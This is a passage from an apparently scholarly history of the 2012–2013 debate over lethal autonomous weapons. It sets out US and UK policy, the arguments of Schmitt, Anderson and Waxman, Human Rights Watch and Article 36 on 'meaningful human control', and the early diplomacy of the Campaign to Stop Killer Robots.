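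One argument for leaving the standard this open is that the right amount of judgement depends on the weapon. For a missile defence at sea, it may be the decision to switch the system on, while for a sniper it may be every decision up to pulling the trigger. A fixed rule would be too strict for one or too loose for the other. But an undefined standard is hard to break. An official who thinks the decision to switch on a weapon over a city is enough judgement can approve that weapon without contradicting the text.

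The directive is much more specific about engineering. The department wanted above all to avoid "unintended engagements", meaning damage to people or objects that operators did not intend to attack. The directive requires realistic tests against an enemy who adapts, and further tests whenever the software changes. A weapon must finish its attack within the time the commander intended, or else break off or request further instructions. Trained operators must be able to understand the controls and see the weapon's status, and must know how to turn its functions on and off. These conditions are useful for human control and would help the overloaded operator with twelve guns, but his superiors could not use them to judge when he has too many.

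### What the directive permits

Under the directive, three kinds of weapon go through the department's ordinary approval process. Semi-autonomous weapons may use lethal force, but those on unmanned vehicles must not start choosing their own targets if the communication link fails. Human-supervised autonomous weapons may defend bases and vehicles with people in them against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle, but may not select humans as targets. Autonomous weapons without such supervision may use only non-lethal, non-physical force against equipment, such as jamming a radar.

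Everything else, including any robot that hunts enemy soldiers on its own, needs approval before formal development and again before it goes into service. Both times, the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for acquisition and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve it. They must confirm that the weapon allows appropriate levels of human judgement, that its safeguards and tests are adequate, and that it has passed a legal review. If the military need is urgent, the deputy secretary of defense may waive all these requirements except the legal review.

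Campaigners disagreed about what the directive meant for a ban. Six days after its release, Gubrud (2012) wrote in *DoD Directive on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* that the directive looked at first glance like "a stony rejection" of the ban that ICRAC and Human Rights Watch wanted, because it presumed that the United States would develop and use autonomous weapons. The following April, Human Rights Watch viewed the directive more favorably, as in effect a temporary moratorium on lethal fully autonomous weapons, though one with loopholes.

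The directive's text is closer to Gubrud's reading, because it sets out how officials can approve a weapon rather than barring approval for a time, as a moratorium would. It may still have slowed the development of such weapons, because few programme managers want to ask three of the Pentagon's most senior officials to approve a controversial one. According to talking points the department prepared at the time, it had no plans for lethal autonomous weapons other than supervised ones for local defence.

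The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) replaced the 2012 text on 25 January 2023 but kept the requirement of "appropriate levels of human judgment". A defence official described the update as "a clarification, not a major change". Human Rights Watch complained in its *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023) that the department had missed a chance to clear up the ambiguity.

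### Schmitt's reply: a bad use does not make a bad weapon

Michael Schmitt, who chaired the international law department at the US Naval War College but was writing in a personal capacity, published the most detailed legal criticism of *Losing Humanity* in February 2013. Schmitt (2013) argued in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* that Human Rights Watch had confused weapons that are unlawful in themselves with lawful weapons used unlawfully. A rifle remains a lawful weapon even if a soldier murders a civilian with it, while a biological weapon is unlawful even if an army uses it only against enemy troops.

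His main example was the Scud, an inaccurate missile that Iraq fired during the Gulf War of 1990–91. Firing it at cities was plainly illegal, because it could not reliably hit any military target in them. But an army could lawfully fire the same missile at troops in open desert, so the missile itself was not illegal. Schmitt applied this reasoning to a robot completely unable to tell a soldier from a civilian. The robot would endanger no civilians if an army sent it against a tank formation in a remote desert, or if a warship launched it on the high seas far from shipping routes. A weapon is indiscriminate in itself only if, given its intended use, an attacker could never use it with discrimination.

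Schmitt thought the law still limited what engineers could build. A weapon for attacking people in cities would be unlawful from the start unless it could distinguish fighters from civilians. A weapon without that ability would need limits on where it could go or how long it could operate, to keep it out of populated areas.

Schmitt also accused Human Rights Watch of holding machines to a higher standard than people. Enemies have disguised themselves as civilians for centuries, and nobody has outlawed human-operated weapons because the disguise sometimes works. Pilots routinely fire missiles at aircraft they cannot see, without reading anyone's intentions. In 1994, two American fighters made a close visual pass over two American helicopters in northern Iraq, mistook them for Iraqi ones and shot them down. On the USS Vincennes, a case Arkin had also cited, the ship's computers correctly showed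 the airliner climbing, but the crew believed it was descending to attack. On compassion, Schmitt pointed to Rwanda, the Balkans and Darfur as places where human emotion had led to terrible suffering.

Schmitt concluded that existing law already dealt with the dangers. If fully autonomous weapons were as incapable as Human Rights Watch claimed, they would already be illegal, and no new treaty would be needed. If they were more capable than that, a ban would give up weapons that might harm fewer civilians than the ones already in use. He thought it was too early to decide this while, in his view, no such weapon had got past the design stage. Thurnher, whom Human Rights Watch had cited on rubber stamps, then co-wrote a follow-up article with Schmitt, *Out of the loop*, which called the report a "scathing critique" that had started an important debate.

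Schmitt was right that full autonomy alone does not make a weapon unlawful, and Human Rights Watch had written as if it nearly did. The dispute continues in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025), which repeats the charge that critics of autonomous weapons misunderstand the rule of distinction and define the weapons too broadly.

Schmitt's argument is weaker where civilians are present. He required weapons used in cities to have the ability that Human Rights Watch thought robots would lack, so in that setting the two sides disagreed mainly about future technology. Schmitt listed sensors that could measure an object's shape and speed, identify its engine and intercept its communications. These help a weapon recognise a tank much more than they help it work out why a man is running. The law also requires an attacker to treat a person as a civilian if doubt would make a reasonable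 attacker hesitate, and Schmitt acknowledged that a standard based on human reasonableness is difficult to turn into an algorithm.

The desert example also depends on a commander, who makes the robot lawful by checking that no civilians are there and confining it to that area. Schmitt stressed that engineers and operators always set some limits, and quoted a Pentagon advisory board's statement that humans supervise all autonomous systems "at some level". Campaigners could accept this and still object, because if some human control is always present, its presence proves very little and the argument has to be about how much is enough.

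### Anderson and Waxman: automation in small steps

Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman published a first version of their case against a ban in the journal *Policy Review* in December 2012, and a longer one, *Law and Ethics for Autonomous Weapon Systems*, the following April. They expected armies to hand decisions over to machines gradually, and gave the example of a small robot that scouts ahead of infantry in a town with snipers. At first it recognises enemy weapons and alerts an operator, who decides whether to fire. In the next version, it fires unless the operator vetoes the attack. Later it fires by itself and asks for permission only if it expects civilian casualties above a certain level.

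Each step has a practical reason. An enemy can jam or hack the link between the robot and its operator, which tempts engineers to build robots that don't need the link. The link may also be too slow, particularly if the enemy's machines are faster than people. Anderson and Waxman thought that most early autonomous weapons would operate where the legal problems are smallest, for example against missiles or submarines. They thought critics were wrong to start with the hardest case, a robot in a crowded city.

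They opposed leaving the matter to the market. They predicted that somebody, perhaps in Russia or China, would build and sell a weapon that shoots at anything firing a gun, without regard for nearby civilians. Such a weapon is much easier to make than a lawful one. They proposed that the United States and its partners apply strict legal reviews to every new weapon, explain their standards publicly and persuade other states to adopt them. They acknowledged that this would require the Pentagon to be less secretive than it prefers.

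Their moral argument was that a ban would harm people too. In *Armed Robots*, in The New Republic, they wrote that nobody could say how much automation might reduce the harms of war. They thought it would be wrong not to seek those gains, and especially harmful to ban research before anyone knew what they were. They are right that a treaty against developing such weapons would make it hard to find out whether Arkin's robot could work.

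But the sniper robot is also a good argument for the Human Rights Watch definition. Anderson and Waxman imagined a version between the one that needs permission and the one that acts alone, in which an operator has a veto. Elsewhere in the paper, they described an observer with "very little time" to use a veto. The operator would stay at the console as the robot got faster, until the veto no longer made a difference, and nobody would announce that humans had left the loop. If automation does arrive this way, a rule that only requires a human to be present will still be satisfied. Anderson and Waxman saw gradual change as a reason a ban would fail, but it also makes a standard for the quality of human control more necessary, and their own system of legal reviews would need one.

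### The reply from Human Rights Watch

Human Rights Watch answered its critics in a question-and-answer document in October 2013 and in a memorandum to CCW delegates that November. It rejected the claim that existing law makes a treaty unnecessary. The rules on distinction and proportionality govern only attacks, it argued, while a treaty could also stop governments from developing, stockpiling or selling a weapon. States had banned landmines, cluster munitions and blinding lasers, even though the general rules already applied to them, because a specific prohibition is clearer and carries more stigma.

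Legal reviews did not reassure Human Rights Watch, because two states may reach opposite conclusions about the same weapon. Anderson and Waxman hoped that states would gradually converge on common standards. That could happen, but it depends on governments sharing information about their newest weapons with rivals.

Human Rights Watch replied to the desert example by arguing that armies would not keep the weapon in the desert, because once they owned it they would be tempted to use it wherever it gave them an advantage. Schmitt's own example of the Scud supports this. The Scud was lawful because an army could fire it at troops in open country, but Iraq repeatedly fired it at cities. Schmitt also wrote that the unlawful use of lawful weapons is "far from rare". But armies misuse artillery too, and states have not banned it, so the risk of misuse can't justify a ban without the objections about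 accountability and human judgement.

Human Rights Watch argued, as Moyes later did, that a weapon becomes harder to ban once governments have invested in it. It also did not think better technology would remove the problem, because a more accurate robot would still be a machine deciding to kill, and there might still be nobody to answer for its mistakes. Someone who gives most weight to the number of civilians killed will not find this decisive, because if a robot halved that number, the lives saved would count strongly in its favor.

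Armies would give up less under a ban than Anderson and Waxman implied, though. Sensors that detect civilians and software that calculates blast damage can also help a human operator, and a treaty like the one Human Rights Watch proposed would leave armies free to use them. They would lose only the advantages that come from removing the human, chiefly speed and the ability to fight without a communication link. Those advantages matter a great deal against incoming missiles, which is why almost everyone made an exception for Phalanx, but they matter less when the target is a man with a rifle who may be a shepherd and the operator has time to wait.

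## April 2013: Article 36 sets out the phrase

Much of the case against killer robots in 2012 rested on what robots could not do. Sharkey doubted that they could recognise a civilian, and Human Rights Watch imagined one misreading two children with toy guns. That winter, in a set of reflections titled *Killer robots debate gets serious*, Article 36 warned that "it may be unwise" to tie the opposition too tightly to such claims. Every improvement in sensors or software would weaken a case that depended on them.

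Article 36 wanted campaigners to argue about whether machines should have any part in decisions to use violence against people. It also wanted the debate to include non-lethal force and simple weapons, which might be just as troubling as sophisticated ones and arrive sooner. It criticised Directive 3000.09 for allowing autonomous weapons to use non-lethal force, because this suggested that it was acceptable for a machine to decide to use force. These reflections do not contain the words "meaningful human control" or any other test of how much a person must know or do.

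Article 36 proposed a test, meaningful human control, in *Killer Robots* (2013), a short paper on British policy published on 23 April 2013, the day campaigners held their launch events in London. The group had called for a ban a year earlier. It now made the ban part of a broader demand that international law require states to keep individual attacks under meaningful human control. It addressed the paper to the British government, whose ministers had already promised human control without defining it.

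### What ministers promised and what the doctrine allowed

In the House of Lords on 26 March 2013, Lord Harris of Haringey asked the government about its policy on autonomous weapons. Hansard's *Armed Forces* (2013) records the reply of Lord Astor of Hever, a junior defence minister. He said that Britain had no fully autonomous weapons and that nobody was likely to have them for many years, if at all. He added that a few naval defences could operate automatically, but naval personnel would always have a part in "setting the parameters".

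Lord West of Spithead, a former head of the Royal Navy, wondered whether the government was giving up useful defences against missiles and torpedoes. Astor compared automatic weapons to a car's automatic gearbox, which changes gear whenever the car reaches a certain speed. A fully autonomous weapon would depend on artificial intelligence, and people might not be able to predict its decisions in detail. Astor then promised that the operation of weapons systems would "always—always—be under human control".

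Earlier that month, Astor had written that no planned offensive system could attack targets without a human involved in the decision. The word "offensive" left room for defensive guns such as Phalanx. Alistair Burt, a Foreign Office minister, had said that existing international humanitarian law was enough to regulate autonomous weapons and that the government had no plans to call for a ban.

Two years earlier, the UK Ministry of Defence had taken a different line in Joint Doctrine Note 2/11, *The UK Approach to Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2011). It described a drone that watches an area for a certain type of target and reports what it finds to a supervisor. If the supervisor then authorised an attack, the ministry considered it legally no different from an attack by a manned aircraft. It wrote that letting the drone fire on the basis of its own sensors, without a supervisor's approval, would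 be "only a small technical step". It added that "this would be entirely legal" provided the system properly assessed necessity, humanity, distinction and proportionality, and followed the rules of engagement.

Drone Wars UK (2011), a group that monitors British military drones, quoted this passage within three weeks of the note's date. It later claimed, in *New MoD document on use of drones, same old spin*, that the ministry was so horrified by the press coverage that it took the note off its website for six months. Article 36 added a comparison between the passage and the ministers' promises. In its press release, *Campaigners say UK rejection of killer robots is not yet watertight* (2013), Moyes said that clearer rules were needed because of the "divergence" between the two.

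The two positions did not strictly contradict each other, because a government can believe that a weapon would be lawful and still decide not to own it. The ministry stated in the same note that it had "no intention to develop systems that operate without human intervention" in the chain of command over weapons. The note was also not settled policy. Its preface says that it aims to stimulate debate and does not describe a consensus. Shields explained in *Joint Doctrine Note 2/11*, a review for the Royal Air Force's journal, that such notes do not go through the rigorous vetting that formal doctrine does. The note was also inconsistent, because later in the same chapter the ministry wrote that a human in the loop had until then been "a legal requirement". Article 36 did not mention these qualifications.

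But the promises were only policy, and a later government could have dropped them without breaking the law as the note described it. Burt seemed to offer something firmer in the Commons on 17 June 2013. According to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *United Kingdom debating killer robots*, he said that robots would not meet the requirements of humanitarian law and that existing law should therefore prevent their development. The note had also made the legality of a drone firing by itself depend on whether the system could apply the rules. The legal barrier would therefore last only until robots could meet those requirements, and Article 36 had warned campaigners against this kind of argument.

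The ministry's definition of "autonomous" weakened some of the assurances further. In the note, an autonomous system understands "higher level intent and direction" and has a human level of awareness of its situation. A machine that follows rules, however complex, is only "automated". Britain could therefore have bought a drone that finds and bombs tanks by itself and truthfully said that it had no autonomous weapons. Article 36 did not discuss this definition in its paper, but it concentrated on Astor's promise of human control, the assurance that did not depend on how "autonomous" was defined.

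### Why setting the parameters is not enough

Article 36 pointed out that nobody imagines a fully autonomous weapon operating without a human setting some parameters for its mission. An officer might tell a robot to search a province for a month and shoot anyone carrying a rifle, which sets the place, the duration and the type of target. If that counts as human control, every killer robot is under human control and Astor's promise excludes nothing. In its press release, Article 36 made the same objection to any government that might define control as a human order to deploy a weapon, which then selects and attacks individual targets on its own.

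Article 36 noted that some weapons already in use, including missile defences on ships, attack automatically when their sensors detect certain indicators of a target. Defenders of these weapons argue that this is lawful because the user understands what the sensors react to and limits where or for how long the weapon operates. Such limits do matter, because the same weapon can hit different things in different places. During an attack in open sea, a ship's crew can expect a gun that fires at fast incoming objects to hit missiles, but beside a busy airport it might hit something else.

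Article 36 complained that the ministry gave no guidance on how tight these limits had to be. The note says that "a degree of autonomous operation" was probably possible already where targets were easy to distinguish and there was little else around, citing data from two British missiles, Brimstone and ALARM, but that this would be of little help in cluttered cities and coastal waters. Without a standard, an army could start by targeting tanks autonomously in an empty desert, then tanks on a road with other traffic, then pickup trucks with guns on them, without any single step looking like the moment when people gave up control. Anderson and Waxman had expected automation to advance in the same gradual way.

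### The three requirements

Article 36 listed three requirements for meaningful human control: information, action and accountability. It described the list as not necessarily complete.

The information requirement is the longest. The operator and others responsible for planning the attack need adequate information about the target area and the mission's objectives. They must also know why any specific object has come up as a possible target and what the weapon will do in the area, immediately and in the longer term. Someone approving a strike on an electrical substation, for instance, would need to know that it powers a water treatment plant, because people may fall ill weeks after the plant loses power.

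The action requirement is that a human operator must actively initiate the attack. This appears to rule out a weapon that fires unless somebody vetoes it, since it could attack while its operator was asleep. The requirement would probably also rule out Phalanx in its automatic mode, unless switching the gun on counts as initiating the attack, which Article 36 did not specify.

Under the accountability requirement, the people who assess the information and carry out the attack must answer for its outcome. Article 36 did not mention programmers or manufacturers here, although Human Rights Watch had worried about them. Three years later, Article 36's background paper for UN talks, *Key elements of meaningful human control*, extended accountability to the wider system that produces and maintains the weapon.

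These requirements are more useful than the Pentagon's "appropriate levels of human judgment" because a reviewer can check whether they are met. The operator watching twelve guns on one screen may press a button for every shot and accept responsibility for each, but he fails the information requirement because he can't learn in two seconds why the computer has marked a particular figure as a target.

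Still, the requirements are vague and incomplete. "Adequate" information is no more precise than "appropriate" judgement. Asaro had insisted that the operator needs time and training. The list includes neither, although information hardly seems adequate if the operator has no time to read it. The list also omits the ability to stop an attack once it has begun. Article 36 added this in 2016 for weapons that operate over longer periods, along with a requirement that the technology be predictable and reliable.

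The 2016 paper also explains what "meaningful" was supposed to add to the government's promise. Article 36 started from the view that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control. It then argued, much as Asaro had, that pressing a fire button on a computer's prompt, without understanding the situation, is not real control. It concluded that human control is necessary and has to be substantial. The word "meaningful" expresses that requirement without specifying how much control is enough.

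This made the phrase effective as a demand. A minister who had promised human control could hardly deny that he meant meaningful control, so he had to explain what he did mean. Thomas Nash, the director of Article 36, said that Britain risked "sleepwalking" into accepting fully autonomous weapons unless the government explained its promise. But a government can also adopt the phrase without committing to much, as long as it keeps the right to decide what "meaningful" means.

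### Control over each attack

Article 36 demanded control over "individual attacks" because control over a weapon or a war could be too remote. It accepted that one attack may include several target objects, so a commander would not have to approve every tank in a column separately. But it said control stops being meaningful if a weapon carries out several attacks that each need "specific timely consideration of the target, context and anticipated effects".

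In 2016, Article 36 gave a legal reason for choosing this unit. Under Additional Protocol I's rules on precautions, "those who plan or decide upon an attack" must verify the target, choose the weapon, and cancel or suspend the attack if the law requires it. If a commander could treat a month of robot operations across a whole province as one attack, he would make a single judgement of proportionality at the start, weighing all the civilian deaths he expected against all the military advantage. A strike that killed thirty people at a market to destroy one lorry would be plainly unlawful by itself, but the month's operations as a whole might still be judged proportionate.

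Article 36 feared that autonomous weapons would encourage armies to stretch the idea of an attack in this way. National weapons reviews would not prevent this, because the reviewers would apply the same stretched idea.

Existing law offers only partial protection against this. The Protocol defines attacks as acts of violence against the adversary but sets no maximum area or duration. It does forbid armies to bombard clearly separate military objectives in a town as a single objective, which supports Article 36's position where many civilians live close together. Elsewhere the boundary is much less clear. Article 36 accepted that there must be some limit in space, time or concept, but never gave a figure. Without one, a government could agree to control every individual attack and then define "attack" broadly, so the limit matters as much as the definition of "meaningful".

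### How the duty relates to a ban

Article 36 proposed a positive obligation on governments to keep every attack, with any weapon, under meaningful human control. A prohibition follows from this obligation, because a weapon that can only be used without such control would have no lawful use. Article 36 wanted the law to prohibit such weapons explicitly.

Starting from the obligation avoids some of the difficulty of defining killer robots in a way that excludes the Phalanx gun, because how the gun is classified matters less. Its crew may be in control when they switch it on for ten minutes under missile attack, but not when they leave it running for a week near a shipping lane.

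But a duty about attacks is harder to enforce than a ban. Inspectors can, at least in principle, find a prohibited weapon in a factory or warehouse, but they can't tell from looking at it how much an operator will know when he fires it. A duty about attacks also doesn't stop a government from developing the weapon, or a company from selling it to somebody less careful. This is presumably why Article 36 asked for both the duty and a ban. It also wanted Britain to tell arms companies that fully autonomous weapons were incompatible with national policy, and argued that a treaty would stigmatize these weapons even in states that did not join.

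Article 36 pressed the government on why it opposed a treaty. It argued that if Britain thought the law already excluded fully autonomous weapons, it should say so and support a text that made this explicit. If Britain thought the law allowed them, that gap was a further reason for a treaty. Burt's statement in June amounted to saying that the law already excluded them, but he still did not want a ban. A government with no wish to own killer robots may still have reasons to oppose a ban. It may fear that a badly drafted treaty will take away its missile defences, or it may want to leave its successors free to change course. The second reason is hard to reconcile with a promise that contains the word "always".

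### Law and the freedom to disobey

The ministry had called distinction and proportionality problems that are "difficult for a machine to solve". Article 36 thought this view of the law was naive because it assumed that the problems had solutions. No table shows how many civilian deaths are excessive for destroying a given bridge. Lawyers disagree about what counts as civilian harm or military advantage, and about how to deal with uncertainty. Deciding takes a moral judgement, which an individual human now has to make. Other people then defend or condemn the decision, and the law develops partly through these arguments.

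In its longest footnote, Article 36 also argued that the rules of war get their force from people repeatedly choosing to follow them, and that this is the basis of customary law, the unwritten part of international law. Choosing to comply has value only if the person was free not to, but few people would want to deploy a machine that was free to break the law. A machine's compliance therefore can't support the law in the way a soldier's does, and letting machines make these judgements would "mark a fundamental change in the nature of the law".

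This argument would apply even to a robot that never made a mistake, so it does not depend on any prediction about technology and meets the standard Article 36 had set in the winter.

It is doubtful as an account of how law works. If a car has a device that makes speeding impossible, its driver deserves no credit for staying below the limit, but a child crossing the road is just as safe, and the speed limit is no weaker as a law. Customary international law also depends mainly on what states do and what they believe the law requires of them. A state that could build a ruthless robot but builds a restrained one has freely chosen to comply. *Autonomous control is human control*, an article on the ICRC's blog, makes the related objection that people write the software, so its instructions embody decision processes that people have defined. On this view, humans still make the choice, but different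 people make it, and they make it earlier.

Deciding in advance is a real problem for proportionality. A programmer working in March does not know who will be on the bridge in June. She can write a general rule, but she cannot weigh the lives of the people there against the advantage of destroying the bridge that day. Article 36's argument therefore supports the need for judgement in the particular case more strongly than it supports the freedom to disobey. That freedom matters most when the order is unlawful, as in Human Rights Watch's example of the dictator.

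In 2016, Article 36 argued from the law's structure without relying on this freedom. It said that machines do not apply legal rules, because the rules are addressed to people. A missile that homes in on the heat pattern of an armoured vehicle is carrying out a process that a commander took into account when deciding whether the attack was lawful, not obeying the rule of distinction. Few lawyers would object to this argument, but it also proves less. Schmitt could accept it and reply that a commander who sends a robot into an empty desert has made the necessary judgement. Article 36 acknowledged that existing law did not straightforwardly impose a very narrow limit on what an autonomous weapon might do.

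### A drone, a shell and a weapon that roams for days

Article 36 did not test individual weapons against all three requirements, so most of the results that follow are inferences from its wording.

Article 36 quoted the government's assurance that Reaper's weapons depend on commands from the crew, but did not give its own judgment of Reaper strikes. By inference, a crew that watches a truck for an hour and then fires a missile at it meets the action requirement, and the crew and their commanders can be accountable for the strike. Whether the strike meets the information requirement is less certain. If an intelligence officer has told the crew only that the truck is hostile, they don't know why it is a target. Article 36 said that the operator and the planners need this information, which could mean that each of them must have it or that they must have it between them. A remotely controlled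 strike could therefore fail the standard even though a human fired the missile.

The ministry had imagined a drone that fires based on its own sensors. Article 36 did take a position on this case, saying that a human order to deploy a system that then selects and attacks individual targets by itself is not meaningful human control.

A sensor-fuzed shell is harder to classify. Article 36's example was the German SMArt 155, which an artillery crew might fire at a group of tanks several kilometres away. Above the target area, the shell releases two submunitions that descend by parachute, scan the ground and shoot at an armoured vehicle if they detect one. Article 36 reported the argument that such weapons are lawful because the user understands the sensors and controls the place and time, but it did not decide whether this was enough.

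The crew meets the action requirement by firing the gun, and it can be as accountable as any other artillery crew. But it does not meet a strict reading of the information requirement, because it cannot know why a submunition selects a specific vehicle seconds before impact. On a looser reading, the crew knows the reason in advance, because a forward observer has seen tanks in the field and the sensors are designed to detect tanks. This reading is probably right, since Article 36 allowed one attack to include several objects and did not propose to outlaw every weapon that homes in on its target. Even so, the observer's report has to be recent. If the tanks have left and a farmer is driving a bulldozer across the field, the crew is firing on outdated information.

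A final case is an armed aircraft that roams over a region for four days and attacks any radar it finds. If it can attack several times, it clearly fails Article 36's test, because nobody gives each attack the separate, timely consideration it needs. If the aircraft carries a single warhead and destroys itself on impact, it makes only one attack, so the result has to be inferred from the information requirement. Whoever launched it on Monday does not know whether the radar it finds on Thursday is on a hilltop or on the roof of a hospital. The 2016 paper supports this inference, saying that in environments of equal complexity, a larger area and a longer duration mean less control, though a weapon may be allowed a larger area at sea than on land.

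Joint Doctrine Note 2/11 is surprisingly strict about such a weapon. The ministry wrote that a system's behaviour becomes harder to predict as missions and their surroundings become more complex, so on long missions in complex scenarios the legally responsible person would have to supervise throughout, with a two-way data link that need not be continuous. Article 36 did not quote this passage, which would have been a better starting point for an agreement with the ministry than the words "entirely legal". The roaming aircraft could meet Article 36's standard if it had to use that link to show a person each radar and its surroundings and then wait for an order, because it would then have a human in the loop, as the Reaper does.

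### Who used the words first

Most accounts credit Article 36 with coining the term "meaningful human control". *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies*, a 2014 paper from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), does so while noting that people had spoken of "human control" over weapons before. In 2015, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, attributed the phrase less specifically to "some proponents of a ban". In 2016, Article 36 claimed credit only for the longer expression "meaningful human control over individual attacks".

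The phrase is older than the April paper. Gubrud used it in the essay he posted on ICRAC's website on 19 November 2012, writing that events around defensive guns such as Phalanx happen "too rapidly for meaningful human control". Article 36 therefore did not coin the phrase, if coining means writing it first. Gubrud may not have been the first either, since the words are ordinary English and engineers had been writing about human control of machines for decades. A complete search of military journals, human-factors research and older volumes of Hansard might well find an earlier example.

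The phrase does not appear in the British documents that Article 36 was criticising. Astor promised "human control" in the Lords, without the word "meaningful". The defence ministry's chapter on law and ethics refers to human intervention, supervision and judgement. Ministers discussed the phrase later and treated it as new. In a written answer recorded in the UK Parliament's *Autonomous Weapons* (2014), Astor called it "an emergent concept".

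Gubrud used the words to say that such control was impossible in a particular situation, and he then argued for an exception there. He did not define them or list any conditions, and he could have written "effective human control" without changing his argument. The principle he wanted governments to adopt was that force must be "fully under human control". Asaro's "meaningfully involved" had come closer to the later idea, but Asaro did not use the phrase.

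Article 36 used the phrase "meaningful human control" about a dozen times in a few pages. It made such control its first demand to the British government, applied it to individual attacks, listed its requirements and proposed it as a rule of international law. These are the contributions that UNIDIR and others can properly credit to Article 36, and none of them is in Gubrud's essay.

Article 36 may still have taken the words from Gubrud. Its staff belonged to ICRAC, as the April paper states, and his essay had been on ICRAC's website for five months. They could have read it there, but this does not show that they did. Two groups working on the same problem could easily have chosen the same adjective for "human control" independently, especially after Asaro and Human Rights Watch had both explained why a human presence was not enough.

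## The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots takes up the phrase, October 2012 to November 2013

The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that included Article 36, launched in London on the day Article 36 published its paper. The coalition's launch statement did not contain the words "meaningful human control". Seven months later, the coalition was using the phrase to explain the purpose of a ban, and governments had agreed to discuss killer robots in the CCW.

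### The founders and their demand

Representatives of seven NGOs founded the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots at a meeting in New York on 19 October 2012, a month before *Losing Humanity*, according to the coalition's launch press release, *Urgent Action Needed to Ban Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2013). By the launch, nine NGOs sat on the steering committee, and the coalition did not specify which seven had been in New York. Five worked internationally: Human Rights Watch, ICRAC, the Nobel Women's Initiative, the Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs, and the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom. The other four were national groups: Article 36 in Britain, the Association for Aid and Relief in Japan, Mines Action Canada, and IKV Pax Christi in the Netherlands. Mary Wareham of Human Rights Watch became the coordinator.

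Many of the leading figures had worked together before. Jody Williams, the landmine campaign's former coordinator, spoke for the Nobel Women's Initiative. Steve Goose of Human Rights Watch chaired the international coalition against landmines and cluster munitions, and Thomas Nash of Article 36 had coordinated the campaign against cluster munitions until 2011.

Article 36 hosted the campaign's launch. On 22 April 2013, 60 people from 33 NGOs spent the day planning the campaign, and the programme for 23 April included a news conference and a stunt with a talking robot outside Parliament. Article 36 told reporters that in March 2012 it had become the first NGO to call for a ban. This is doubtful because Landmine Action, with Moyes as its spokesman, already wanted a treaty in 2008. Some press coverage confused Article 36 with the coalition. The International Business Times' *Rage Against The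 Machines* treated the whole campaign as Article 36's own and quoted Nash's demand for meaningful human control, so its readers could easily have taken the phrase for the coalition's.

The coalition demanded a "pre-emptive and comprehensive ban": an international treaty, national laws and other measures were to stop anyone from developing, producing or using fully autonomous weapons. This was more than campaigners had won on blinding lasers, because that protocol did not ban production.

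The coalition described the weapons as able to select and attack targets without any human intervention, and said it wanted to prohibit taking a human "out-of-the-loop" in targeting and attack decisions. Read literally, this is narrower than the definition in *Losing Humanity*. The operator with twelve guns on one screen and two seconds to decide is still on the loop, so a treaty in those words might not have covered his guns. In its own launch-day release, Human Rights Watch (2013) quoted Goose as saying that a human should always be "in-the-loop" for battlefield decisions. A treaty requiring that would cover the twelve guns, but it would also outlaw Phalanx in its automatic mode, which campaigners generally did not want. Press releases are not treaty drafts, but campaigners had trouble explaining what they meant in the language of the loop.

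On 23 April, "meaningful human control" was Article 36's policy but not yet the coalition's. The words "human control" appear once in the coalition's release, without "meaningful", where Williams calls such control "essential to protect humanity" from a new method of warfare. Nash, quoted in the same release, did not use the phrase either, although in Article 36's statement that day he asked for "meaningful human control over every individual attack".

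The coalition's reasons for a ban were mostly those of Human Rights Watch. It wrote that fully autonomous weapons "would not meet the requirements of the laws of war", the kind of prediction Article 36 had advised campaigners not to rely on.

### Heyns and the call for moratoria

Governments first debated the weapons in the Human Rights Council, a UN body in Geneva, because of a report by Christof Heyns, a South African law professor. He was the UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions, an independent expert who reports to the Council on unlawful killing. Heyns (2013), in *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions*, called the weapons "lethal autonomous robotics". He wrote about humans in, on and out of the loop, but not about meaningful human control. The report is dated 9 April, two weeks before Article 36's paper.

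Heyns conceded more to Arkin's side than the coalition did. He agreed that robots would not act out of panic or revenge and could hold their fire, and added that they do not rape. He thought a weapon set only to return fire on a traditional battlefield might satisfy humanitarian law. He also reported the argument that armies could even have a duty to use robots if the robots complied with the law better than people did.

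But for Heyns the "overriding" question was whether it is wrong in itself for a machine to decide to kill anyone, even an enemy soldier. If it is, no level of accuracy can justify the weapon. Heyns leaned towards thinking it was wrong. He wrote that machines should not have power over life and death because they lack morality and mortality, and that a human being ought to make the decision and take responsibility for each life lost. Yet his conclusions required those who wanted to deploy the robots to show that "specific uses" should be permitted in particular circumstances, which nobody could do if it were already settled that such killing is always wrong. He may have asked for a pause rather than a permanent ban because he had left that question open.

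Heyns shared Human Rights Watch's doubts about supervision. A robot may decide in nanoseconds, using information its supervisor can't practically access, and he thought this effectively left the supervisor out of the loop. He also described a "wider loop", in which people program the robot's goals and switch it on and off. Every autonomous weapon leaves people in that loop, so it was much the same minimal control that Article 36 rejected as insufficient.

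Later summaries of Heyns's main recommendation vary. He asked the Council to call on all states for national moratoria on "at least the testing, production, assembly, transfer, acquisition, deployment and use" of the weapons until states had agreed on an international framework. The list does not include development, but Article 36's *States discuss UN expert report on 'lethal autonomous robotics'* (2013) described a moratorium on development. In 2014 Human Rights Watch listed only production, transfer, acquisition and use. Heyns contributed to the confusion by calling on 30 May for a global pause in "development and deployment", according to a UN press release reproduced by Lawfare.

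Under the report's wording, a company could have kept designing a killer robot and writing its targeting software, as long as it did not test or build one. The words "at least" left states free to restrict more. Heyns gave no reason for leaving development out, but elsewhere in the report he noted that respect for scientific freedom discourages governments from regulating research, and that the same robot can defuse bombs or carry a gun.

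He also proposed a panel of experts in fields from robotics to military operations and philosophy, which would publish a report within a year.

States discussed his report on 30 May 2013. Article 36 counted 24 of them, while the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Consensus* (2013) counted 20 nations and listed the European Union's statement separately. Pakistan wanted a pre-emptive ban like the one on blinding lasers, and Cuba and Sierra Leone supported a moratorium. Britain opposed both, arguing that existing law was sufficient, and Article 36 thought Britain was the only state to reject the moratorium. The European Union also considered existing law sufficient but was willing to talk in an arms control forum. Brazil and France suggested the CCW as the forum.

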